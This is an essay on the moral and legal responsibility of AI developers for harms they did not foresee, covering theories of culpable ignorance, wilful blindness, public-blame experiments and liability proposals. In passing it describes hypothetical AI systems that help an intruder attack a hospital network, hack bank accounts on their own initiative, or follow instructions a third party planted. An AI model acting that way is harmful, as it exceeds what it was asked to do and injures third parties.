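In one version of the earlier example, the software company whose model helped an intruder break into a hospital's records could have known what the model could do. Suppose the company's evaluator chose a cheap test, with one prompt for each task and no tools. The model failed, and the company, which honestly did not know that the model could break into a network, told its customers that it could not.

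The philosopher Rik Peels distinguishes several kinds of ignorance, which Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo (2025) set out in *Ignorance as an excuse, formally*. A person is in disbelieving ignorance of a truth if they believe it is false, in suspending ignorance if they have considered it and withhold judgement, and in deep ignorance if they have never considered it. Peels argues that disbelieving and deep ignorance can excuse someone fully, but suspending ignorance can excuse them only in part.

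He gives the example of a father who hands his daughter a piece of chocolate that a maniac has poisoned. If the father had no reason to suspect anything, he isn't to blame at all. But suppose he had heard on the news that someone was poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood and noticed the wrapper was open, but reasoned that the family often leaves chocolate half-eaten and gave it to her anyway. He would be less blameworthy than if he had known about the poison, but still to blame.

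Developers who say they did not know may be claiming any of these:

- "We tested for it, and the model can't do it." The developer disbelieved. This is the evaluator's position, and roughly that of Meta's researchers, although "aren't likely" leaves some room for doubt.
- "We could not rule it out." The developer suspended judgement, like the father who had heard the news.
- "It never occurred to us." The developer was deeply ignorant. This is most believable when nobody in the field had thought of the ability either, or when no test could have revealed it.

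A developer's own records may show that it is making the wrong claim. Stein-Perlman points out that when Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, it said its version of LAB-Bench, a biology test, was no longer valid for ruling out danger. For its next models, it reported only that they scored below the threshold. A low score on a test that cannot rule out a danger is no reason to think the danger is absent, so a developer in that position should suspend judgement unless it has other evidence.

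Peels's scheme seems to favour overconfidence. An evaluator who trusts a poor test gets a full excuse, while a more careful colleague who admits doubts gets only a partial one. Asking how the evaluator became so sure avoids this result.

### The choice that left the evaluator ignorant

Holly Smith calls an act or omission a "benighting act" if it leaves a person without a true belief about whether their later conduct is wrong. In the treadmill example, John starts the machine because he thinks the button is a light switch. Throwing away the instruction booklet when he took the job at the gym would have been a benighting act. The evaluator's benighting act was choosing the cheap test, which left her unaware that the description she later approved was false.

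If she deserves blame for choosing the test, she may also deserve derivative blame for the false description. Most philosophers accept that ignorance does not fully excuse someone who is to blame for being ignorant.

Smith had in mind a person who keeps herself ignorant. In a company, one person often causes another's ignorance. If a manager allowed only one afternoon for testing, that decision kept the evaluator and everyone who relied on her report ignorant. The evaluator might then have a good excuse that the manager lacks.

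### How the regress excuses almost everyone

Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen accept that blame can be derivative, but they think it must trace back to blame that is not derivative, and that the conditions for such blame are very demanding. Their argument, as reconstructed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies to the evaluator as follows.

1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is blameworthy only if she is to blame for the ignorance. The evaluator approved a false description but believed it, so everything depends on whether she is to blame for believing it.
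2. People cannot decide at will what to believe. Once the evaluator had seen the model fail, she couldn't simply choose to think it capable. If she is to blame for her belief, it must be because of something she did earlier, and the obvious candidate is choosing the cheap test.
3. Choosing a test is an act like any other, so she is to blame for it only if she knew it was wrong or was to blame for not knowing. Suppose she thought that one prompt for each task was normal practice. Then she was ignorant at this stage too.
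4. To blame her for that ignorance, we have to go back further. Perhaps she had skipped a paper showing how much tools improve a model's scores. But she is to blame for skipping it only if she knew that she ought to read it, and she may have thought that she had more urgent things to do.
5. The search can end only at an act that she did while consciously believing it was wrong, all things considered. Philosophers call this clear-eyed akrasia. If the evaluator thought "I really ought to run the longer test" and then went home, her blame starts there and carries forward to what followed. If there was no such moment, she is blameless.

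Such moments are probably rare. People who cut corners usually persuade themselves that it doesn't matter, and Rosen distinguishes this ordinary weakness from akrasia. The evaluator may begin by thinking that she ought to run the longer test, then grow less sure as the deadline approaches. By the time she acts, she believes the short test is good enough and no longer thinks she is doing wrong. Zimmerman concludes that people are seldom to blame for what they do in ignorance. Rosen draws the more sceptical conclusion that we can almost never tell who is to blame, because we can hardly see into other people's minds or even our own.

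The argument also covers moral ignorance. If the evaluator sincerely believed that a company owes outsiders no more testing than the law requires, she gets the same excuse as if she had misread a score. Rosen even extends the argument to someone who knows an act is morally wrong but thinks self-interest sometimes outweighs morality.

In a company like Boeing, where many people share the work, it would be even harder to find someone who had the guilty thought. Few people would accept that a badly run testing department is therefore blameless. But the argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to say which premise is false.

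### Beliefs at the back of the mind

The mildest reply is that the evaluator need not have been thinking about her duty at the time. Ishtiyaque Haji gives the example of Tara, who orders a third gin and tonic. She knows she shouldn't get drunk, even if the thought doesn't cross her mind at the bar. Philosophers call a belief dispositional when a person holds it without having it consciously in mind.

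Zimmerman objects that a belief plays no part in a person's reasons unless it is conscious. Peels answers that someone can decide to go to the park because she wants a break and believes her friends often go there, even if she isn't thinking about her friends at that moment. Neil Levy's objection is harder to answer. He argues that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could reach by explicit reasoning, and that nobody can reason explicitly from a thought they aren't having.

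Even so, it would be odd if people could escape blame by not thinking about what they are doing. An evaluator who has told colleagues for years that simple prompts understate what models can do still believes it when she uses one, even if it isn't on her mind. If dispositional beliefs count, she can't use ignorance as an excuse, though a newcomer who never learned this still can.

Philip Robichaud proposes an even lower standard for blame. Most drivers don't believe they must check their brake lights before every journey, but they may believe it would be good to. Robichaud thinks that belief is enough to make them blameworthy if the lights fail and someone dies. The evaluator may likewise have thought it would be good to try the model with a debugger. Levy replies that when people have some reason to do a thing but no decisive one, chance determines whether they do it, so it is unfair to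 expect them to do it.

### What the evaluator could have noticed

George Sher, Randolph Clarke and Fernando Rudy-Hiller reject the assumption that blame has to begin with awareness. In Sher's example, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A dispute there delays her for hours, she forgets the dog, and it collapses from the heat. She had no ill will toward the dog, and she did nothing wrong earlier, since collecting the children had never taken long before. She still seems blameworthy. On the capacity view, she is to blame because she should have remembered the dog and could have.

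Rudy-Hiller's version, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, requires that the person had the capacity to become aware of the relevant fact, had a fair opportunity to use that capacity, and ought to have been aware of the fact. Rudy-Hiller adds that the ignorance must itself be blameworthy, while Clarke thinks it need only fall below a reasonable standard.

Meta's researchers probably had the capacity. Papers published in 2021 and 2022, which Glazunov and Brand cite, had shown that models do better when they can write out their reasoning. In the paper that reports their tests, Bhatt and colleagues explain that models now come with tools for running code because they are weak at calculation but "can dynamically author code that can solve these problems". Yet their exploitation tests, which often depend on exact calculation, did not give the models such a tool.

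It is harder to say when someone has a capacity they did not use. Sher says that a person could have remembered something if she would have done so in a suitable range of similar situations. Levy asks how wide the range should be. If Alessandra would rarely remember the dog on days like that one, it is doubtful that she could have. Clarke and Rudy-Hiller look at past performance instead, but people can lose abilities they once had. METR's 0.51 shows that someone could get more out of the Claude model, but not that Anthropic's staff could have done so with the time and methods they had.

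Critics also object that noticing something is not an act. We don't choose which thoughts come to us, so it seems unfair to blame Alessandra because one didn't. This objection has much less force against a developer, because a company finds out what its model can do by paying people to run tests, and it decides how many people to pay and for how long.

### Incuriosity

William FitzPatrick accepts that the evaluator is to blame for the false description only if she is to blame for her ignorance. But he thinks she can be to blame for it even if she never knowingly did wrong, when the ignorance comes from an intellectual vice such as overconfidence, laziness, dogmatism or incuriosity. His example is Mr Potter, a ruthless businessman who thinks his methods are merely aggressive. Mr Potter could reasonably have learned better, given his abilities and the society he lives in, but he didn't because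 he dismissed every challenge.

This reply applies well to testing, because a low score is often welcome. An evaluator's team that investigates every surprisingly high score but accepts every low one is treating the evidence unevenly. Its members may not see this as a fault, but FitzPatrick would still blame them if they could reasonably have been expected to do better.

Levy thinks this is unfair to Mr Potter, who has no reason to change, given what he believes. He considers the objections to his methods and finds them worthless, so careful reasoning won't change his mind. An evaluator convinced that language models are overrated could likewise say she had no reason to question a low score. But unlike Mr Potter, she has an outside check, because another laboratory can rerun her test and publish a different number. If she sees a result like METR's and ignores it, it is much harder to say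 that she had no reason to reconsider.

Matthew Talbert, by contrast, argues that a person's conduct can express contempt for others even if she is not at fault for her moral ignorance, and that this contempt is enough for blame. His argument could apply to an evaluator who thinks the safety of outsiders is none of the company's business, but not to the more ordinary evaluator who cares about hospitals and has only misjudged her test.

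### Acting on a doubt

Alexander Guerrero replies with a principle for people who have doubts, which he calls "Don't Know, Don't Kill". If someone knows that she doesn't know whether a living thing has significant moral status, she is blameworthy for killing it, unless she believes that something of real moral importance compels her to. His main example is eating meat. Her ignorance may be nobody's fault, because the question is hard, but she is to blame for acting despite it. Guerrero therefore doesn't need to trace her blame to an earlier lapse.

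Under an analogous principle, developers who know that they don't know whether a model is harmless would not treat it as harmless. This reverses the advantage that Peels's scheme seemed to give overconfidence. A developer that says "we could not rule it out" has admitted the doubt that makes caution necessary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Doing so is roughly consistent with Guerrero's principle, provided the safeguards worked.

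Read strictly, however, the principle might stop every release, because no test can show the most a model can do. Guerrero's exception for morally important reasons helps a little, since a useful model may save lives. A company can also be cautious without withholding the model, by limiting access, watching for misuse or wording its claims more carefully. How much it should do depends on how serious the possible harm is.

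The principle has no application to an evaluator who has no doubts. For her, the question is still whether she should have had some.

### Testing better, or claiming less

The capacity view is the most plausible one for a company, because it bases responsibility on what the company could have found out and whether it ought to have tried. Both depend on when the company ran its tests. *Frontier Lag* recounts that in 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research described an "evals gap", in which models that fail a simple test without tools often succeed with better elicitation. An evaluator in early 2024 could perhaps be excused for thinking a single prompt was a fair test, but a professional evaluator in late 2026 could not.

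In Meta's defence, the single-prompt test had a legitimate purpose. Bhatt and colleagues were introducing a new set of tests, and they said they ran them on a few models to demonstrate their use rather than to survey the field. Using a single prompt is quick and treats every model alike. Their mistake was to draw a conclusion about cyberattack and defence in general from what models could do in one reply without tools. They could have avoided it by running a better test or making a narrower claim.

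A developer making a narrower claim has to mention what the test left out, or readers will take the claim for a broader one. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that evaluation reports give the version of the system, the task, how the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, what counted as success, and the assumptions that connect the result to a real risk. Reporting these details costs little compared with testing, so a small developer that can't afford METR's methods can still do it. Meta did much of this in 2024. It published its code and described its settings, which let Glazunov and Brand repeat the tests and correct the result within two months.

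## Experiments on developers who ignored a test and developers who ran none

Meta's researchers ran a weak test and believed the result. A developer might instead discover during testing that a model is dangerous and release it anyway, or skip the tests that would have revealed the danger. If blame depends on knowledge, the developer who found the danger deserves more blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked members of the public to judge two such developers.

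### Two developers and a robbed bank

For the fourth of their five experiments, Carro and Lagnado recruited 160 British and American adults online and analysed answers from 159. Everyone read that a popular AI system had hacked hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, costing millions of dollars. One group of 81 read that the developer had learned from its own tests, before release, that the system could identify banking infrastructure and suggest ways to attack it, but had released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. The other 78 read that the developer had done too little security testing by current technical standards, and that experts thought it could have anticipated the failure with proper testing. The participants then rated the developer on scales from 0 to 100.

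| Average rating of the developer | Found the danger and released anyway | Did not test enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How far it caused the harm | 77.89 | 81.76 |
| How much it is to blame | 77.77 | 82.23 |
| How far it could foresee the harm | 80.77 | 61.67 |

The differences in causality and blame could be due to chance, and Carro and Lagnado conclude that participants judged the two developers similarly. The difference in foreseeability is too large to be due to chance. Participants apparently noticed that one developer knew more, but they did not blame that developer more.

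Carro and Lagnado describe the less informed developer as having run no security evaluations, but participants read only that it "failed to conduct sufficient security evaluations". The experiment therefore compares a developer who knew with one who tested too little. Participants might have judged a developer who ran no tests more harshly.

The lack of a clear difference in blame also doesn't rule out a real one. The answers varied enough that the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 points more blame for the developer who tested too little to about 4 points more for the one who knew.

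A bigger problem is that the two stories differ in more than the developer's conduct. In the story about the developer who knew, a malicious user named Henry Brown tells the system to make money by breaking into bank accounts. In the other story, Brown only asks it to make money quickly, and the system decides by itself to hack the bank while he is out. With these changes, Brown's average blame fell from 87.54 in the first story to 36.42 in the second, while the system's rose from 49.19 to 68.49.

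A villain in the story may reduce the blame participants give the developer. If so, the developer who knew would have scored higher than 77.77 alongside an innocent user, and the experiment has hidden extra blame for knowing. Some evidence suggests that blame for one party affects blame for another, even though participants rated each on a separate scale. When Brown made the vague request in an earlier experiment with no developer, his average blame was 49.73, about 13 points higher than when the story included one. But the bias could also run the other way. The developer who tested too little says that Brown should have been watching the system, and participants may have blamed it more for making excuses.

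A better experiment would keep Brown's request the same and change only what the developer found out. The existing results suggest that people do not readily accept a developer's failure to test properly as an excuse, but can't show whether people think that failure is as bad as ignoring a test.

Carro and Lagnado also say their results count against the idea of a responsibility gap, because participants held the developer responsible even when the system chose to hack the bank. The results show that people find someone to blame, but the responsibility gap is about whether that person deserves the blame.

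### When the AI cannot be at fault

Participants gave the AI system a good deal of blame, but a court can't assign it fault, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (November 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied where that blame goes. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four stories about harm involving AI, such as a system deleting a business's data or leaking an author's manuscript. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the deployer (the company that provides the system to users). The researchers then told them that the system could not be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

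About 36% of the jurors had given the system some of the fault in at least one story. In the manuscript story, three of them started by giving 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the system. One juror moved all of the system's 15% to the deployer. Another raised everyone else's share in proportion, giving the victim 12%, the deployer 47% and the user 41%. The third gave the victim 25%, the deployer 30% and the user 45%, so the deployer's share fell.

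In 73% of the answers that had blamed the system, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user. This figure includes jurors who raised everyone's share in proportion, which left their comparison of the people and companies unchanged. Without them the figure is 27%, which better measures how often jurors shifted blame away from the deployer. Even 27% may be too high, since some jurors may have changed their answers just because they were asked again. No group divided the fault twice with the system still on the list, which would have tested for this.

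The study is about deployers, which may have bought their models from other companies. Still, it suggests that when people blame an AI system, they don't always blame the companies behind it. Nguyen and colleagues propose letting victims collect full compensation from any company or user who was careless with the system. This would help victims when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves.

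### Choosing not to find out

Carro and Lagnado's story doesn't explain why the developer tested too little. The developer may have been disorganised, or may have suspected what the tests would show and preferred not to know. Lawyers call the second case wilful ignorance, or wilful blindness, and courts often treat it as knowledge.

A leading American case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A stranger approached Jewell in a bar in Tijuana and offered him $100 to drive a car across the border. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the back seat. Jewell said he did not know about the drugs. There was evidence that he knew about the compartment and had avoided finding out what was in it so that he could deny responsibility if caught. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict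 him even if he was unaware of the drugs, as long as his ignorance was entirely the result of "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth".

The jury convicted him, and the appeals court upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. It reasoned that "deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are equally culpable", a claim now known as the equal culpability thesis. The court also worried that drug traffickers would exploit deliberate ignorance if it were a defence.

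In his dissent, Anthony Kennedy, later a Supreme Court justice, imagined a mother on holiday in Mexico who gives her child a gift-wrapped package. The child decides to take it home without finding out what is inside. This ignorance is deliberate, but the child has done nothing wrong unless aware of a high probability that the package contains drugs. Kennedy also argued that if a law requires knowledge, a court cannot substitute another state of mind just because it is equally bad. This second objection has little bearing on moral blame, which doesn't depend on how a legislature worded an offence.

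Kennedy's first objection has largely prevailed. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, now requires jurors to find that the defendant was aware of a high probability of the fact and deliberately avoided learning the truth. It excludes anyone who actually believed the opposite or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". Simons (2022) notes that some courts still do not really require proof of deliberate avoidance.

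Under this instruction, an evaluator who sincerely trusts a weak test is not wilfully ignorant, and neither is a developer who merely forgot to arrange a better one. Even a developer who knows that new models often have surprising abilities might not count as wilfully ignorant, because knowing that is much weaker than believing that this model can probably rob a bank.

Sarch (2019), in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant*, uses a looser definition that would cover more developers. On his account, people are wilfully ignorant if they seriously suspect something and deliberately fail to take reasonable steps to find out. They need not think it probable, since a 30% or 40% chance can be enough. Sarch adds that the necessary level of suspicion may depend on how much harm is at stake. On that view, a developer who suspects that its model could help someone build a biological weapon would need less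 suspicion to be wilfully ignorant than one who suspects that its model could write rude emails.

The definition also requires that the developer could have found out. A developer that releases a model despite suspecting a danger is not wilfully ignorant if no available test could have confirmed the danger. It may still be reckless, meaning that it knowingly takes an unjustified risk.

### Is refusing to look as bad as knowing?

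Sarch's own example is the head of a car company who suspects that managers are faking emissions tests. When his advisers offer to investigate, he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters and never mention the matter again. His suspicion turns out to be correct. It is hard to see why he should be better off than an executive who let the investigation go ahead, read the report and did nothing.

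But the executive who read the report was sure the fraud was happening, while the one who refused the investigation thought it might not be. Ordinarily it is worse to do something you know will cause harm than something you think might. Anyone who defends the equal culpability thesis has to explain what makes up for this difference.

Sarch's explanation is that the person who refuses to look does two things wrong. Anyone who suspects that they are about to do harm has a duty to find out more, if they reasonably can. In an example from *Review of Criminally Ignorant*, someone who suspects that a pair of trainers is stolen ought to look into it before buying them. A person who breaches this duty and goes ahead has both neglected to find out and taken the risk of doing harm. Sarch thinks that when the neglect is bad enough, the two wrongs together are as bad as acting with knowledge.

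*Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (Sarch, 2017) argues that many courts apply too broadly the thesis that willful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge. *Knowledge by Any Other Name*, a response to Sarch's book, lists his conditions in order. The person must first foresee the risk, know that she can investigate it without undue harm, and decide not to. Later she must act while still aware of the risk.

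The broad thesis fails in cases where a developer has a good reason not to run a test. Suppose the software company from the earlier example thinks there is a one-in-three chance that its model can break into a hospital's network. The only way to find out is to try it on a working hospital, which could endanger patients. The company decides not to run the test and sells the model to a few vetted customers, one of whom uses it to attack a hospital. Selling the model at all may have been reckless. But the company deliberately remained ignorant with good reason, so it is less blameworthy than a company that sold the model on the same terms knowing it could do this. Real developers can seldom use this excuse, because they can build a practice network and test the model there.

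The legal philosopher David Luban instead asks what the person would have done if they had known. Suppose a manager turns down a test and would have sold the model whatever it showed. Her ignorance made no difference to the hospital, so it seems wrong for it to affect how much she is blamed. Another manager turns down the same test but would have stopped the sale if she had seen the model succeed. She was weak, but she is less indifferent to hospitals than the first manager. But nobody can be sure what either of them would have done, perhaps including the managers themselves. It is also odd to blame someone for a choice she never had to make. Sarch rejects Luban's version of the thesis too.

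The philosopher Jan Willem Wieland thinks the thesis holds when the two people's motives are equally bad. If one company avoids a test to protect its launch date, and another ignores a bad result for the same reason, they are equally to blame. This explains why the company that spared the working hospital, which had a decent motive, deserves less blame. But blame can't depend on motive alone. If two companies care only about their launch dates, the one with a faint suspicion is taking a smaller risk with other people's safety than the one that is certain.

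Wieland has also argued that people can be wilfully ignorant without suspecting anything. Sarch illustrates this with a host who dislikes a guest with a seafood allergy and, partly for that reason, never thinks to check the salad dressing. Sarch accepts that this may be wilful ignorance in a moral sense, but not in criminal law, where he would call it negligence. Ignorance of this kind in a company would be close to the incuriosity that FitzPatrick blames, for instance if nobody asked awkward questions about a product everyone wanted to launch.

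Sarch's argument is the most useful for judging developers, because it depends on facts that a company's records can show: whether staff raised a concern, whether a suitable test existed, and who decided not to run it. It also suggests that participants in the bank experiment were right about some developers and wrong about others. A developer who suspected that its system could attack banks, and skipped an affordable test to save time, is about as bad as one who ran the test and ignored the result. A developer who failed to run the test merely because it was disorganised is less blameworthy, though still at fault.

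The car executive's order keeps his advisers ignorant as well as himself. Sarch argues that when employees culpably keep colleagues ignorant, the law can treat the company as if it had the missing knowledge. This would prevent a company from escaping blame by making sure nobody in it knows too much.

### What a developer gains by not looking

Suppose the software company is deciding whether to spend two weeks testing its model on a practice network. If the model fails to break in, the company has lost two weeks and gained some reassurance. If the model breaks in, the company has to fix it, restrict it or warn people, or else knowingly release a dangerous model. If the company skips the test, it can release the model now and say later that nobody knew. So if blame depends on knowledge, the company has a reason not to test, and that reason is strongest when it expects the model to break in.

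In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane finds a similar problem in the law, which often limits liability to reasonably foreseeable harms. Ordinary people are bad at predicting what an AI system will do because they expect it to behave like a person. The company that made it could predict much more with time and money, but it has the least incentive to try.

In the bank experiment, participants thought the developer who had tested too little was less able to foresee the harm but no less to blame for it. A court that considers foreseeability might therefore judge a developer that avoids tests less harshly than the public would.

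Rane also describes a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. The defendants long maintained that they did not have the data that would show the cause. The plaintiffs eventually hired a forensic expert to recover it, and the jury awarded $329 million. The case shows that a claim of ignorance can fail, but that overcoming it can take a lot of work.

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish model cards with results from tests of how their systems could go wrong, and some of their tests have found serious dangers. Rane is therefore mistaken when she writes that they publish no such tests. Companies have other reasons to test, including their reputations and their customers' demands. But a model card does not usually list the tests that a company considered and decided not to run, so the incentive not to test may still affect what the card includes.

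### Judging developers by how well they looked

Rane proposes judging developers by their diligence. Courts would start by presuming that an AI system's behaviour is unpredictable and unlike a person's, and that nobody should use the system where its decisions could do serious harm. A developer could rebut these presumptions with evidence, which a developer that had run no tests would lack. It could publish detailed analyses of the system's behaviour, let independent testers try the system on a realistic range of uses, and give them the data and code they need to check the results. It would also need a new review before selling the system for a different purpose.

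Courts would then ask how well the developer had looked, including whether the tests resembled real use of the system, whether anyone had removed embarrassing results, and who had supplied the test data. Rane also suggests that regulators could offer safe harbours (protection from some penalties) to developers who go out of their way to report dangers, at least in low-risk or exceptional cases.

Rane's proposal removes much of the advantage of ignorance, because a developer that didn't test is judged by what it should have found. In Sarch's account, the duty to investigate begins only when someone has a suspicion, so a company could avoid the duty by discouraging suspicion. Rane's proposal closes this gap by requiring developers to test even if they suspect nothing. That is a reasonable demand on a company that sells a system to millions of people, although it would be too much to ask of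 someone buying trainers.

The presumption against use where serious harm is possible is harder to apply to general-purpose models, because the same model can write a birthday message and advise on a drug dose, and its developer can't test every use. If read strictly, the presumption would apply to nearly every such model until its developer had produced an impossible amount of evidence. It works better for systems with a single use, like self-driving cars and hiring tools, which are Rane's main examples.

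A developer can also easily fake diligence by running the tests it knows a court will ask about and avoiding the one that worries its engineers. Once it has done enough to satisfy the court, further testing again brings mostly risk. Sarch's duty helps because a specific suspicion would oblige the developer to go beyond the standard tests. A court would need to see internal messages as well as the published results, since a list of completed tests won't show that a manager refused an engineer's request for another.

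Finally, testing well cannot be the only standard. The developer in the bank story that found the danger had used state-of-the-art tests and looked more carefully than the other one, but it released the system unchanged to get ahead of its competitors. Rewarding it for its testing alone would be absurd, and Rane's proposal avoids this only if courts also ask what a developer did with its results. A safe harbour should therefore protect a developer that reports a danger only if it also acts on the danger, for example by delaying the release or restricting who can use the system.

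## The spam filter whose mistakes nobody could predict

A system may do harm that nobody foresaw even if its developer tested it diligently and published the results honestly. Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025) give an example in *Mele's Digital Zygote*. A clinic emails a parent that their only child has tested positive for HIV, but a spam filter built on a neural network catches the message. The parent doesn't know to start treatment, and the child dies.

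Suppose the developer trained the filter carefully and truthfully told users that it sometimes makes mistakes. Nobody at the company could have predicted that it would block this message.

### Matthias and the machines that learn

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in 2004 in *The responsibility gap*, which begins with ordinary machines. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. Users learn what a product will do from its manual or, in the case of a candle, from common knowledge. That knowledge gives them control over the product, and responsibility depends on control. If the product does something else, responsibility returns to the maker.

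Matthias argues that this arrangement fails for machines that learn. A conventional programmer can find and correct a faulty instruction, but the maker of a neural network can only test it. If the network goes on learning after the sale, even the test results go out of date. Some of these machines also learn by trial and error, so they cannot learn without making errors.

Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. She misses an important meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually achieve the shortest average waiting time, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait, so Matthias concludes that it cannot justly be held responsible. The building's owner has no better control over the lift. Matthias thinks it is unrealistic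 for society to refuse to use such machines, so society faces harms for which nobody is responsible.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents. Neither the developers nor the user who gives an agent a task can predict what it will do, because it may make errors, be misaligned or follow instructions that a third party has planted.

Matthias concedes that the lift's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. He also excuses the programmer of a cancer-detection system for its false alarms only "if the limitations of the machine are clearly known beforehand", so a developer that hid its filter's error rate could not use this excuse.

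### Five facts and a dilemma

Søgaard and Stamatiou try to show exactly why a network's mistakes are unpredictable. They rely on five facts.

1. Training begins by setting the network's parameters, of which there may be billions, to random numbers.
2. The network then learns from randomly chosen batches of data, and the training program adjusts the parameters a little after each batch to reduce the error.
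3. This process does not reach the best possible settings.
4. It can end in any of a huge number of settings that no small change would improve. For some networks, that number grows exponentially with the number of parameters.
5. The data that the network meets in use are open-ended and change over time.

Two filters trained by the same method could therefore classify the clinic's email differently, and the developer could not predict which one it would get.

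One argument for blaming the developer appeals to negligence. Developers know how to make errors less likely, so they are to blame for the foreseeable errors that they failed to prevent. But if no error is foreseeable, by this argument they are to blame for none. Another argument is that developers profit from everything the network gets right, so they should be responsible for everything it gets wrong. Søgaard and Stamatiou see no principled position between holding the developer responsible for all of the filter's mistakes and for none of them, because nothing separates the foreseeable errors from the others.

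They don't think industry standards solve the problem. A developer that ignores accepted standards is blameworthy for that, but a network will sometimes do harm even if its developer follows them all. It is also unclear whether the AI industry can set its own standard of care, since past practice is a poor guide to a technology that is still changing.

### Diana and Ernie

Søgaard and Stamatiou then compare networks with people, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Diana knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe. She creates a zygote, or fertilised egg, in a woman called Mary, and designs it so that the resulting person, Ernie, will make a decision thirty years later that brings about an event she wants. Mele asked whether Ernie is responsible for the event, but Søgaard and Stamatiou are more interested in the intuition that Diana is.

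In their version, Diana is an ordinary programmer and Ernie is a network with 80 billion parameters. She still wants the event to happen and trains the network to bring it about. But she can't work out what it will do with every possible input, so it is no longer obvious that she is responsible if the event occurs. The developer of the spam filter has neither the original Diana's foresight nor her intention.

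John Martin Fischer replied to Mele with a more ordinary case. Mary and her partner John conceive Ernie in the usual way, hoping that he will do a certain thing in thirty years. Fischer thinks they are not responsible when he does it, and that Diana isn't responsible in Mele's case either. Søgaard and Stamatiou think the cases differ because Diana can foresee what Ernie will do and his parents can't.

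They argue that the five facts are also true of people. Chance affects our genes, our experiences come in an unpredictable order, nothing suggests that we develop in the best possible way, and our brains can be in a vast number of states. So human actions are as unforeseeable as a network's outputs, and it is no harder to assign responsibility for a network's mistakes than for a person's. They conclude that there is no responsibility gap peculiar to AI, and that the problem is the traditional idea of responsibility.

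The comparison leaves out who can be blamed. When the adult Ernie does something wrong, people can blame him, so it doesn't matter much that his parents could not have predicted it, but nobody can sensibly blame a spam filter. Even if people and networks are equally unpredictable, replacing a human clerk with a network removes someone who could have been at fault.

### What the judges said in Palsgraf

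The legal version of the dilemma comes from *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, a 1928 American case. A railway guard helping a passenger onto a train knocked a package out of the passenger's arms. The package contained fireworks, though nothing about it showed this, and it exploded. The shock knocked over some scales a good distance away, injuring Helen Palsgraf, who was waiting for another train.

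The jury found for Palsgraf. Søgaard and Stamatiou write that the jury was split, but the disagreement was among the judges of New York's highest court, who decided for the railway by four votes to three. Benjamin Cardozo wrote for the majority that the guard's conduct did not wrong Palsgraf, because nobody could have foreseen any danger to a person standing so far away. William Andrews, dissenting, thought that a careless act wrongs anyone it actually injures, provided the injury is closely enough connected to it.

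As Søgaard and Stamatiou read the case, the majority held that people are liable only for types of harm that foreseeably flow from their negligence, and the minority held that a negligent person is liable for every consequence. They argue that courts can't apply the majority's rule to a neural network because they can't decide which of its outputs were foreseeable. The minority's rule would make developers liable for everything. The guard's case raises the same difficulty, so people are again no easier to judge than networks.

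This overstates the reach of the minority's rule. The rule requires a negligent act, so it would not make a careful developer liable for anything. Andrews also limited it to closely connected harms. The majority's rule is easier to apply than Søgaard and Stamatiou suggest, because it concerns types of harm. Lawyers can argue about how broadly to describe a type, but anyone who builds a spam filter knows that it will block some important messages, even if the randomness of training makes it hard to predict which ones.

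Their definition of foreseeability is also too narrow. They call an event foreseeable if most people would think it highly probable. But someone who puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger has only about a 17% chance of killing him, and it would be absurd to call the death unforeseeable.

### Ten thousand lost messages

Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate messages, or about 10,000 out of 10 million. The developer can predict this total quite accurately even though it cannot predict any single error. If the errors are independent, the total will nearly always be between 9,800 and 10,200.

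Most lost messages do little harm, so the developer also needs to estimate how many will do serious harm. Suppose one legitimate message in 100,000 contains an urgent medical result, and the filter is as likely to block such a message as any other legitimate one.

| Legitimate messages handled | Messages wrongly blocked | Urgent results among them, on average | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
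| 10 million | 10,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 1 | about 63% |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 10 | over 99.9% |

A small company might reasonably hope that its filter will never block an urgent result, but a company that handles a billion messages can be practically certain that its filter will. Whether a developer can predict this mistake therefore depends on how many messages its filter handles, even when the software is the same.

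Real errors are not independent, and averages can mislead. A filter that starts to flag a clinic's address as spam may block all of its messages at once. An email about a sexually transmitted infection may also resemble advertisements for sex or medicines. If the filter blocks 2% of such messages, it will lose an average of two of the 100 urgent results in the first row, whereas an error rate of 0.1% would give about a one-in-ten chance of losing any. A developer that advertised the 0.1% rate would be right about ordinary mail but would understate the danger to patients by a factor of twenty.

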